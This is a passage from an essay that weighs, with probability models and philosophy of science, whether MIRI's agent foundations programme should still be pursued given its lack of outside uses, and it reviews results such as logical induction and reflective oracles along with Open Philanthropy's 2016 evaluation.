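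Hisano and Sornette also found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, so most were too recent to have waited very long. The list also seemed to be missing many conjectures that people settled within a few years or decades, perhaps because a conjecture becomes famous by resisting proof. That bias makes waits look longer than they are. Stories about unplanned uses probably share it, since people are less likely to retell a use that arrived after three years. Hisano and Sornette could not reject an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 years, but three other shapes fitted about as well, and they concluded that the data were too few and too uneven to show much.

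A complete list followed from the beginning would be better, but only if somebody followed it for long enough. Medical statisticians have studied this problem because some patients are cured and will never relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain the standard model, in which the share of patients without a relapse at time *t* is

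*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) + *pS*ᵤ(*t*).

Here 1 − *p* is the share of patients who are cured, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of the uncured who have not relapsed by time *t*. If barren formalisms replace cured patients, the expression is the denominator of the updating formula. The study has to last longer than the longest time any uncured patient takes to relapse. Otherwise, we cannot tell whether a patient who is still well at the end is cured or will relapse later.

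Suppose a historian follows 1,000 formalisms for twelve years and 66 find an unplanned use. This result fits the example above, in which 20% of formalisms are fruitful and the mean lag is 30 years. It fits equally well if 9% are fruitful with a mean lag of 10 years, or 36% with a mean lag of 60 years. But the chance that a formalism still without a use is fruitful would be 3% if the mean lag is 10 years and 32% if it is 60. The dates of the 66 uses would help a little. About 43 would fall in the first six years if the mean lag were 10 years, compared with 36 if it were 30 years and 35 if it were 60. The historian might be able to rule out a mean lag of 10 years, but could not tell 30 years from 60.

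Medical researchers make errors of this sort too. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis of six cancer trials in which early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, in an unpredictable direction. According to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024), researchers who judge by eye that they have waited long enough can overestimate the share of patients who are cured. The equivalent mistake here would be to conclude that formalisms that are slow to prove useful never will.

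### The shape of the delays

People in other fields have to hear of a formalism and learn it before they can use it, which makes it hard to believe the assumption that a fruitful one is as likely to find a use in its first year as in its thirtieth. The next table recalculates the 30-year row for other shapes of the lag distribution, keeping the mean lag at 30 years and *p* at 20%.

| How the lags are spread | Chance of being fruitful after 12 years without a use | Chance of a first use in the next five years |
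|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| No uses for 10 years, then the same chance every year | 18.4% | 4.1% |
| Evenly over 60 years | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Half the formalisms average 10 years, half average 50 | 12.0% | 2.1% |

The ten-year delay is an exception to the trade-off in the first table. Under this assumption, the lack of uses lowers confidence less than it would under a constant rate, and an early payoff is also more likely. A defender of agent foundations should prefer this assumption because it makes the first ten years nearly irrelevant and puts the most promising period right after them.

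The argument that outside uses take about ten years to appear has some support. Algorithmic complexity was 15 years old when Paul used it to study limits on computation, and it had little outside use before that. But military researchers were using game theory within a few years, and two cases chosen because they succeeded can't establish a general ten-year delay. If a formalism still has no use after 30 years, the chance that it is fruitful is 8.4% whether we assume a ten-year delay or a constant rate. A defender who relies on the delay should therefore expect uses to start appearing soon, and should lose confidence faster than someone who assumes a constant rate if they don't.

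### What the clock should measure

So far *t* has been the number of years since the agenda was announced. The choice of starting date can matter more than the shape of the lag distribution. With a 30-year mean lag, the chance is 15.2% if we start from logical induction in 2016. It falls to 3.1% if we treat MIRI's work on logical uncertainty as a continuation of what Gaifman began in 1964, which would mean 62 years without an unplanned use.

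The formula also treats agent foundations as a single formalism. If its four main topics were separate formalisms, each with an independent 20% chance of being fruitful, the chance that at least one was fruitful would have been 59% at the start, and with a 30-year mean lag it would now be 46%. But the topics share people, methods and assumptions about what an agent is, so they will probably succeed or fail together more often than independent projects would. The right figure on these inputs is between 14% and 46%.

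Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, because a formalism that two people work on has had less chance to prove useful than one that two hundred people work on. The alternative is to count researcher-years, the total time that people have spent on it. Davidson made this change when estimating the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from the lack of success up to the end of 2020. His central estimate rose from 4% to 8%, because he expected the number of AI researchers to keep growing quickly.

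We can roughly estimate the researcher-years spent on agent foundations from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists ten full-time researchers at MIRI, two at CORAL, five at Dovetail Research and one at Orthogonal. If each group had kept that number from the announcement of the agenda, or from its own founding if later, until October 2026 (June 2024 for MIRI), the total would be about 140. The true figure could be quite different, because the staff numbers are guesses based largely on team pages and LinkedIn, and they leave out academics and independent researchers outside the four groups. The analysis also assumes that every group was always as big as it is now, which its author agrees overstates the early years. A member of Dovetail, commenting on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, said the group averaged two people that year rather than five.

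To use the count, we have to know how many researcher-years other formalisms needed, which is even less certain than how many years they took. If they had a mean lag of 30 years with ten researchers each, or 300 researcher-years, agent foundations would have a 13.6% chance of being fruitful, close to the 14.4% we get using calendar years. With thirty researchers each, the mean would be 900 researcher-years and the chance would be 17.6%.

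So critics who compare agent foundations with larger fields are too harsh, but counting researcher-years instead of calendar years also makes a first use look less likely in the near future. Since MIRI's team closed, the listed groups have had about eight researchers in total, which would give 40 researcher-years over the next five years. The chance of a first use in that time is 1.7% if the other formalisms had ten researchers each and 0.8% if they had thirty, compared with 2.2% when counting calendar years. Davidson's change of measure made success look closer because the number of researchers was rising, whereas in agent foundations it has fallen.

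The number of researchers measures how much work has gone into producing the formalism. But an unplanned use depends on outsiders. Game theorists proved many theorems between 1944 and 1973, and biologists made little use of them. A better measure might be the number of outsiders with suitable problems who have come across the formalism. Nobody has this figure for agent foundations, though MIRI's secrecy after 2018 must have slowed its growth.

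The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much this can matter. Ships spent a month listening for the acoustic beacons attached to its flight recorders and heard nothing. Investigators later asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to work out where the wreck was most likely to be, given that every search had failed. Their paper, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), describes how they multiplied the probability of each location by the chance that the searches would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one.

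Stone and colleagues estimated that ships within range had a 77% chance of hearing at least one beacon, allowing for the possibility that the crash had destroyed them. If a patch of seabed had a 10% chance of containing the wreck before the ships passed over it, hearing nothing would reduce that to 2.5%. But if the beacons were dead, the chance should have stayed at 10%. Stone and colleagues had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. In April 2011, searchers found the wreck in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly and that had a high probability on the second map. Investigators recovered only one beacon with its recorder, and in tests it gave no signal even with a full battery. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the final search would have missed the wreck if its planners had ruled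 out that area.

If outsiders never saw a result, its lack of outside uses is no evidence of whether it is fruitful. If secrecy and obscurity halved the rate at which outsiders came across agent foundations, that would be equivalent to doubling the mean lag. The 60-year row would then apply instead of the 30-year row, giving a 17.0% chance that the field is fruitful and a 1.4% chance of an outside use in the next five years. The five-year figure would improve only if the work became better known.

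### When early signs are missing too

The formula uses only the fact that a formalism has had no unplanned use. If the formalism has also shown no early signs of one, such as adoption by outsiders, the chance that it will ever have one should fall further. How much further depends on how often formalisms that never have an unplanned use still show those signs.

Suppose that among formalisms without an unplanned use at age twelve, 60% of the fruitful ones and 20% of the barren ones have shown some early sign. Then about 54 of the 134 fruitful formalisms in the first example would have shown no sign, as would 640 of the 800 barren ones. A formalism with neither a use nor a sign would have about a 54 in 694 chance of being fruitful, or 7.7%, compared with 14.4% if we knew only that it had no use. That is nearly as low as the figure in the 10-year row of the first table, although the mean lag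 here is still 30 years. A formalism with a sign but no use would have a chance of about 33%, which is higher than the 20% that all the formalisms started with.

These percentages are invented, like the others, and they may overstate how much early signs matter. General system theory had many outside users after ten years and still disappointed. If useless formalisms attract early followers as often as useful ones do, a lack of followers is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 14.4%. The update is large only for signs that useless formalisms rarely show.

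## Philosophers on when to give up on a research programme

A probability estimate can show how much a long wait should lower confidence in a theory, but not when to stop working on it. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, philosophers of science disagreed about whether any general rule can distinguish a slow research programme from a failed one, and they soon began to argue about who should decide.

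### Lakatos on patience

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought we should judge research programmes instead of single theories. A programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, a few claims that its researchers refuse to give up. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and researchers change these assumptions when a prediction fails. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians kept the laws and revised something else, such as their assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light. Sometimes they proposed an unknown planet whose gravity would explain the deviation.

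Researchers could protect any theory forever in this way, so Lakatos distinguished good revisions from bad ones. A programme is progressive if its new versions keep predicting novel facts and some of the predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it returned 72 years later, after both men had died. A programme is degenerating if its revisions only explain facts after somebody else has found them. Lakatos's favourite example was Marxism, whose supporters kept explaining away failed predictions, such as the prediction that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrial country.

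At first Lakatos counted only the prediction of previously unknown facts as progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), his co-author Elie Zahar persuaded him to count a known fact too, if the programme's founders had not devised its core to explain that fact. For example, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein designed general relativity to solve other problems, but it also accounted for the shift. Progress in Zahar's sense resembles an unplanned use, since in both cases a theory solves a problem it was not built for.

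Lakatos asked critics to be lenient with young programmes, which "may take decades before they get off the ground". The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, trailed a rival theory for decades. It overtook the rival in 1905, when Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid.

This supports the lag argument only in part, because Lakatos attached a condition. He would shelter a young programme "for a while" from a powerful rival only if it would count as progressive had the rival not existed. It may therefore lag behind its competitors, but it must still make progress by its own measure. A mathematical programme predicts few observable facts, so the nearest equivalent to such progress is probably later theorems solving problems that earlier ones left open, without a special assumption for each.

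### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher at Berkeley and a close friend of Lakatos, thought that leniency ruined the standard. Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), made the objection in a single paragraph of the last section. It has five steps:

1. Lakatos gives a theory time to develop and judges it only in the long run.
2. A programme that looks as if it is degenerating may be at the start of a much longer period of advance.
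3. So without a time limit, the standard never tells anyone to stop.
4. With a time limit, the original reason for patience still applies when the time runs out: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"
5. So the standard is either empty or arbitrary, and an arbitrary limit is open to much the same criticism that Lakatos made of people who reject theories at the first failure.

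Lakatos's own circle provided an example of the second step. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were a degenerating programme compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the episode "a bit embarrassing" for Lakatos's method, although the method allows for such reversals. Agent foundations is about twelve years old, so it has existed for about a year less than it took Flynn to overturn Urbach's verdict.

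The fourth step is the weakest. It shows that no particular year is the right one to stop, but forty years without progress could still count against a programme more than four. A funder can lower her confidence a little each year and stop when another year no longer seems worth its cost. She doesn't need a date that everyone would accept. But she does need some idea of how long successful programmes usually take, and Lakatos's standard doesn't supply one, so Feyerabend was right that the standard is not enough on its own to decide when to stop.

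Feyerabend defended what he called the principle of tenacity, that scientists should choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even through considerable difficulties. Theories can improve, and the evidence against them can be wrong. For example, physicists took about twenty-five years to explain the troublesome results that D. C. Miller got when he repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment, a test of whether the earth moves through an ether. Feyerabend paired tenacity with proliferation, the introduction of new theories even when the accepted one seems to have no faults. He wanted people to persist with unpopular ideas while facing competition from other theories.

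### Lakatos's reply, and who ends up deciding

In a note to *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising researchers what to do. He held that a researcher may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, as long as she does not deny its poor public record. He wrote that it is "perfectly rational to play a risky game" but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk.

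He then added that researchers have less freedom than this suggests, because they can mostly do such work only in private. He thought editors of scientific journals should refuse their papers, and "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." In a footnote he admitted that such decisions will be controversial and require common sense, and that it must be possible to appeal them.

The reply answers half of the objection. The standard is no longer empty, because it forbids researchers to misreport their results and requires editors and funders to withhold support. The reply also begins to answer the other half. Lakatos expected the papers of a degenerating programme to consist mainly of solemn restatements and ad hoc repairs. An editor could recognise these by reading them, without considering the programme's age, and could still accept a later paper that contained a real advance.

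A funder has to decide before the next paper exists. If she refuses money because the last five papers were poor, Feyerabend can ask why she did not wait for the sixth, and Lakatos gives her no answer except common sense. He has moved the problem from the researcher to the funder, whose decision matters more. A programme without money is less likely to recover, and its failure to recover will seem to confirm that she was right.

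Motterlini (2001), in *Reconstructing Lakatos*, reports that Feyerabend similarly accused Lakatos of enforcing his standards through social pressure instead of argument. Lakatos was also inconsistent about giving advice. In another reply to critics from 1971, he wrote that he could say whether scientists had made progress, but that he could not and did not wish to advise them about where to seek it. Yet he did advise foundations, if not scientists, when he told them to withhold money.

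Lakatos did not want experts to rule unchecked. He attacked the philosopher Stephen Toulmin for describing a science in which only qualified judges may propose changes, writing that "The layman is powerless, the elite self-perpetuating." His safeguard was to make the scores and the rules public. Outsiders can then challenge a funder's decision, which makes the funder accountable, but she still has to choose when to stop.

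Lakatos never wrote a fuller reply. Motterlini (2013) reports that he cornered Feyerabend at a party in 1970 and proposed that Feyerabend write down his strange ideas, so that the two could publish them with Lakatos's response. Feyerabend's part became *Against Method*. Lakatos died in February 1974 before writing his. In their surviving letters, he threatens to demolish Feyerabend but doesn't develop a counterargument. The philosopher Alan Musgrave attempted an answer on Lakatos's behalf in 1976, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Musgrave co-wrote, still treats the problem as open.

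### Working on a theory without believing it

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher, thought that much of this dispute came from confusing the decision to accept a theory with the decision to pursue it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he recommended accepting the research tradition that has solved the most important problems overall, after subtracting the difficulties it has created. But he thought it rational to pursue a tradition that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if its total is still much lower.

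Suppose an old tradition has solved 200 problems and now solves two a year, while a new one has solved only nine, all in the last three years. On Laudan's account, a scientist should accept the old tradition but may reasonably work on the new one. He used this distinction to explain why chemists took John Dalton's atomic theory seriously in the early nineteenth century, before it could match the achievements of older theories.

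Laudan's rule favours formal work more than Lakatos's does, because it counts removing conceptual problems, such as contradictions, as progress, as well as predicting facts. It also sets no fixed deadline, since a programme loses its claim to attention when it starts solving problems more slowly, whatever its age. But somebody has to decide what counts as one problem and how important it is, and a researcher can raise the measured rate of progress by dividing a question into smaller ones. The rule also gives little guidance on a programme that has only just begun. Feyerabend's question about how long to wait still applies to a programme that has slowed down, because a slow decade may come before a fast one.

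Later philosophers have looked for reasons to pursue a theory that do not depend on how fast it has progressed. In *Epistemic Justification in the Context of Pursuit* (2014), Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer propose judging a theory by its potential to become a coherent and well-supported body of knowledge. They ask how much it already explains and how closely its parts support one another. They also require a programmatic character, which means its supporters have some idea of how to develop it and deal with its problems. Šešelja and Erik Weber had applied a similar approach to continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 and most geologists accepted only in the 1960s. They concluded that the theory was already worth pursuing in the 1920s, although geologists were not yet obliged to believe it.

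Will Fleisher, in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022), asks what kind of reason such considerations provide. A theory may suggest new experiments or offer a helpful analogy, which makes it more useful for finding things out but no more likely to be true. Fleisher calls these inquisitive reasons and argues that they are part of rational inquiry, not just matters of convenience. If he is right, someone can have good intellectual reasons to work on agent foundations even if they think its present theories are probably wrong.

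Jamie Shaw is more sceptical. His *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022) uses Feyerabend's principles to challenge even minimal criteria for which ideas deserve work. *Feyerabend's Well-Ordered Science* (2021) argues that many schemes for allocating research money assume we can predict what research will find, and proposes a lottery instead. A lottery removes the need to pick a stopping date for each programme, but somebody must still judge how much money goes into the draw and who may enter.

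These proposals are more useful for comparing programmes than for deciding when to end one. A theory that meets Šešelja and Straßer's criteria for pursuit in its first year may still meet them in its thirtieth, with the same promising plan and no results.

### String theory as a test case

String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, is the best-known modern example of a theory that has gone decades without a test. Physicists first developed it around 1970 to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and in 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed it as a theory of gravity and the other forces. In most versions, the strings are so small that seeing them directly would take about a million billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. More than fifty years after the 1974 proposal, no experiment has confirmed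 the theory, but many physicists still trust it.

The philosopher Richard Dawid defended that trust in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He gave three arguments, which he thinks are strongest together:

- Physicists have searched hard for another theory that unifies all the forces and have not found a satisfactory one. This suggests that few alternatives exist.
- The theory has explained things that its authors did not set out to explain. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to derive the entropy of certain black holes, and got the value that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had reached in the 1970s by completely different reasoning.
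- Earlier theories in the same field earned trust in a similar way and later passed their tests. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, 48 years later.

The first argument has a mathematical version. Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger showed in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) that, under fairly general assumptions, a failure to find alternatives to a theory should raise its probability. The size of the increase depends on how likely the search was to find an alternative if there was one. Suppose it is equally likely that only one possible theory fits the facts or that ten do, and that if ten do, ours is as likely as any other to be right. Our theory then has a 55% chance of being right. If a large field had a 40% chance of missing all nine alternatives, its failure to find any raises the figure to 74%. If a small group had a 90% chance of missing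 them, its failure raises the figure to only 57%. These numbers are invented, but a large field's failure would raise the probability more than a small group's whenever the large field was more likely to find an alternative.

Dawid's critics dispute both his premises and his conclusion. Carlo Rovelli, a founder of the rival theory loop quantum gravity, replied in *The Dangers of Non-Empirical Confirmation* (2016) that alternatives do exist, including his own. He accepts that physicists use arguments like Dawid's to choose what to work on, but denies that these arguments make a theory reliable. George Ellis and Joe Silk warned in *Nature* in 2014 that exempting elegant theories from experimental tests would damage science. In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), Lee Smolin had already attributed string theory's dominance partly to groupthink and university hiring practices. If he is right, the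 lack of alternatives may only show that few people were paid to look for them. Daniele Oriti concludes in *No Alternative to Proliferation*, much as Feyerabend did, that physicists need more competing theories when experiments are scarce.

In *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* (2021), Frank Cabrera argues that both sides of the quarrel confuse reasons for believing a theory with reasons for working on it, and that Dawid's arguments are better as reasons for working on it. He seems right about unexpected explanations. The black-hole result is a good reason to keep developing string theory, but it can't replace an observation. It only shows that string theory agrees with Hawking's formula, which is itself a theoretical result that nobody has tested on a real black hole.

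String theory also found an unplanned use in mathematics while its planned use in physics was still unrealised. In 1991, 17 years after Scherk and Schwarz's proposal, Philip Candelas and three colleagues used it to predict how many curves of various kinds lie on a certain geometric shape. For one kind they got 317,206,375. The mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme had calculated a different number by computer, but then found an error in their program, and the corrected number matched the physicists'. The match shows that the theory's mathematics had content that people with no stake in the physics could check, though it does not show that particles are strings.

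### A programme that is young, small and silent

Agent foundations differs from string theory in all three respects. It is much younger, only a handful of people work on it full time, and MIRI kept most of its new results private after 2018.

On Lakatos's account, a young programme deserves protection if its published work is progressing, and being small does not count against it. Withholding work is a serious problem, though, because his reply to Feyerabend depends on a public record. MIRI was honest about its policy of withholding work, but outsiders could not assess what they could not read. A funder who relies on Lakatos should judge the programme by its published work or insist on seeing the rest.

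Feyerabend would let agent foundations researchers continue for as long as they liked, but he wouldn't give them any special claim to funding. He would also have little sympathy for secrecy. He valued tenacity partly because people improve their ideas by defending them against critics and rival views, which is hard to do in private.

Laudan's rule is hard to apply to so few people. If eight researchers solve two significant problems one year and one the next, their rate has halved, but chance or one person's illness could explain the drop. Outsiders also can't tell a year of unpublished successes from a year of failures. Šešelja and Straßer's criteria are easier to use, since a reader can judge the explanations and plans in the 2014 agenda without knowing what came later. By now, though, the reader should also ask whether researchers have followed those plans or replaced them with better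 ones.

Dawid's arguments give such a programme the least support. At most a few dozen people have looked for another formal theory of agency, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The field has no record of similar theories that eventually passed their tests. Unexpected connections could still count in its favour, but the mathematicians could confirm the number of curves only because the physicists had published their prediction.

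## What agent foundations has produced, and how reviewers judged it

The published work in agent foundations contains a few precise results about idealised reasoners, but no complete description of one. The best known are logical induction, reflective oracles and functional decision theory. Each replaces an informal puzzle with definitions that other people can check, which is progress towards deconfusion. Researchers are much further from specifying an advanced AI system precisely, since they have yet to combine the three into an account of a single agent.

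### Three results and what they left open

Under standard probability theory, the chance that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7 must be 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π. Someone who cannot compute the digit would more sensibly say one in ten. In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities in cases like this.

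"Logical Induction" treated probabilities as prices in an imaginary market, set by a reasoner. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The traders are computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Suppose a reasoner kept the price at 20 cents for statements that some distant digit of π is 7. A program that sold these shares would pay out about one time in ten, so it would make an average of about 10 cents a share for as long as the mistake lasted. A logical inductor therefore has to bring the price close to 10 cents in the long run.

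MIRI's researchers already had one method that respected the logical relations between statements, and another that learned from patterns such as the frequency of sevens. Soares (2016) writes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the simplest versions of the two were incompatible, and that logical induction came out of attempts to combine their advantages. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, so they give little idea of how good its probabilities are after a given amount of computing. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use, but Soares was not looking for a practical method at this stage. He counted even a very slow algorithm as progress because earlier theories of ideal inference could not be computed at all.

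Reflective oracles are for reasoners who try to predict one another. If a program could ask a reliable oracle whether the program was about to output 1, and then do the opposite, either answer would be wrong. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random in borderline cases. The program now asks whether its probability of outputting 1 is more than one half, and again does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is a borderline case where either answer is allowed.

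Reflective oracles also work for games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If either player chose heads more often than tails, the other would exploit it, and the first would foresee that. Players who consult a reflective oracle about each other choose each side half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium.

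In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised a harder problem of this kind. They showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each one's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability, however small, to what the others will really do. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are unsure which strategies in the set they face. Other theorists proved several impossibility results. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct such a set, which includes every strategy that a computer could carry out.

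They described their solution as "purely theoretical", though computers can approximate it. The approximations eventually get arbitrarily close to the ideal strategies, but there is no general way to tell how close they are at a given moment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, and supplies one. Leike and Taylor co-wrote the correction.

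Functional decision theory deals with agents whose choices others can predict. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Followers of causal decision theory take both, because their choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, and they get $1,000. Followers of evidential decision theory choose the action that would be the best news, so they take only the closed box and get $1 million.

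However, evidential reasoning goes wrong in some medical cases. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a taste for chewing gum, and the gum itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner may give up gum because chewing it would be evidence that she has the gene, although giving it up does nothing for her health. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were settling the result of its calculation everywhere that calculation is carried out. The agent takes only the closed box because the predictor has in effect carried out the same calculation, but it chews the gum because having the gene doesn't depend on that calculation.

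MIRI's researchers gave the theory its present name in 2017, but Soares credits a 2015 paper with a rule that does well in both kinds of case. To apply the rule, an agent has to work out what would follow if its calculation gave a different result from the one it actually gives. This is like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5, and the theory has no general method for doing it. Soares thought a theory of logical uncertainty had to come first. In 2016 he wrote that progress on logical uncertainty had suggested some new ideas about decisions, all at a very early stage.

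### The effort behind the results

These results were cheap by the standards of AI research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then considering whether to fund MIRI, reported in 2016 that MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 and expected to spend between $1.8 million and $2 million in 2016. MIRI therefore spent about $3.5 million, including management and fundraising, over the two years in which its researchers produced logical induction and the first solution to the grain of truth problem.

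By a rough estimate, four groups have put 140 researcher-years into agent foundations since 2014, as much work as a university department of 35 people would do in four years. MIRI's budgets after May 2016 are a poor guide to the cost of agent foundations because they also paid for a second agenda, announced that month, about systems built with machine learning.

### Candidates for an unplanned use

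The lag argument assumes that agent foundations has had no unplanned use, and reflective oracles are the strongest reason to doubt this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025), by a team mostly at Google, develops a theory of how AI agents can learn alongside other agents that are also learning. The usual methods train an agent to repeat what worked before, which is unreliable if the other agents keep changing. In the new theory, an agent predicts its own actions together with everything else, as parts of one universe. Such an agent can infer that a similar agent will probably act as it does, so two identical copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The theory requires the agents' beliefs to contain a grain of truth. The team relies on reflective oracles, which it calls a "landmark mathematical construction", to design agents that meet this condition.

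Outsiders have therefore built on the programme's work, ten years after reflective oracles first appeared. This use was probably planned, since Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano called their 2015 paper *Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Game Theory in Artificial Intelligence*, which nearly describes what the Google team does with them. The team is also not completely independent, because Marcus Hutter, one of its thirteen members, worked with Leike and Taylor on the corrected solution to the grain of truth problem. The team uses the oracles in proofs about ideal agents, not to train a working system. Its agents follow evidential decision theory rather than MIRI's functional decision theory, which was meant to improve on it.

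The other candidates for an unplanned use are weaker. The grain of truth problem came from game theorists who weren't thinking about AI alignment, but the people who solved it belonged to the programme or worked closely with it, and game theory was already one of their intended subjects. A few philosophers have thought highly of MIRI's work on decisions, but that was an intended subject too. A strict reader can reject every candidate, including the Google paper, and keep the lag argument's premise. A reader who counts the Google paper as an unplanned use should put the lag at ten years, and no longer needs the lag argument to excuse reflective oracles.

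### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate because few people outside MIRI had the right background. MIRI submitted work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, and the review covered five papers or results, four on logical uncertainty and one on self-trust. Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student.

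The fifth item was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI, attended a presentation of it and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. At the end, staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

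Before the outside reviews began, Soares forecast how likely the reviewers were to call each paper good rather than "meh" or bad.

| Work reviewed | Forecast chance of "good" from outside reviewers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
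| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | Unfavourable, with objections to the proofs |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | No forecast | No outside review |

The paper on HOL, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer, was reviewed most favorably. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote software that lets the system reason about a proof checker, which may itself reason about another, and so on. Gödel's results prevent such a system from proving itself fully reliable, so each level needs a slightly stronger assumption than the level it verifies. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer calls the results an important milestone and estimates that about 20 people in the world could have begun such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was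 that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a real program that updates itself.

Reviewers were much more critical of *Asymptotic Convergence*, which is about learning to predict the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in "a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to derive them, and a month or two to write a correct proof. Both doubted that its assumptions would hold in practice.

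Open Philanthropy described the work overall as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the HOL paper. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. One MIRI donor thought this was unfair because it gave too little credit for stating the problems precisely. The advisors generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years.

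Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000. It was unsure of its verdict, and noted that the advisor who had thought about the relevant problems for longest, Christiano, tended to be the most optimistic. This could mean that he understood the work better, but people who think a subject worthwhile are also more likely to spend years on it. Open Philanthropy also wanted the grant to encourage more people to work on AI risk, recognise MIRI's early writing on the problem and compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had given to the review.

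The choice of papers probably hurt MIRI. Soares regarded *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as two halves of one result, and he listed the grain of truth paper among the top five. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of impressing outside reviewers, higher than he gave any paper they read. Open Philanthropy did not include the paper. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher might contribute and partly because Christiano had collaborated on some older work. As a result, the review left out the line of research that the Google team later took up.

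### What an unfavourable review can show

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, an unfavourable review is only weak evidence of a lack of progress. Suppose a funder gives a piece of work a 30% chance of being real progress, and reviewers would be unimpressed by 80% of real progress and 95% of other work. An unimpressed reviewer lowers the chance to 27%, while an impressed one raises it to 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a positive review can be much stronger evidence than a negative one when nearly all reviews are negative.

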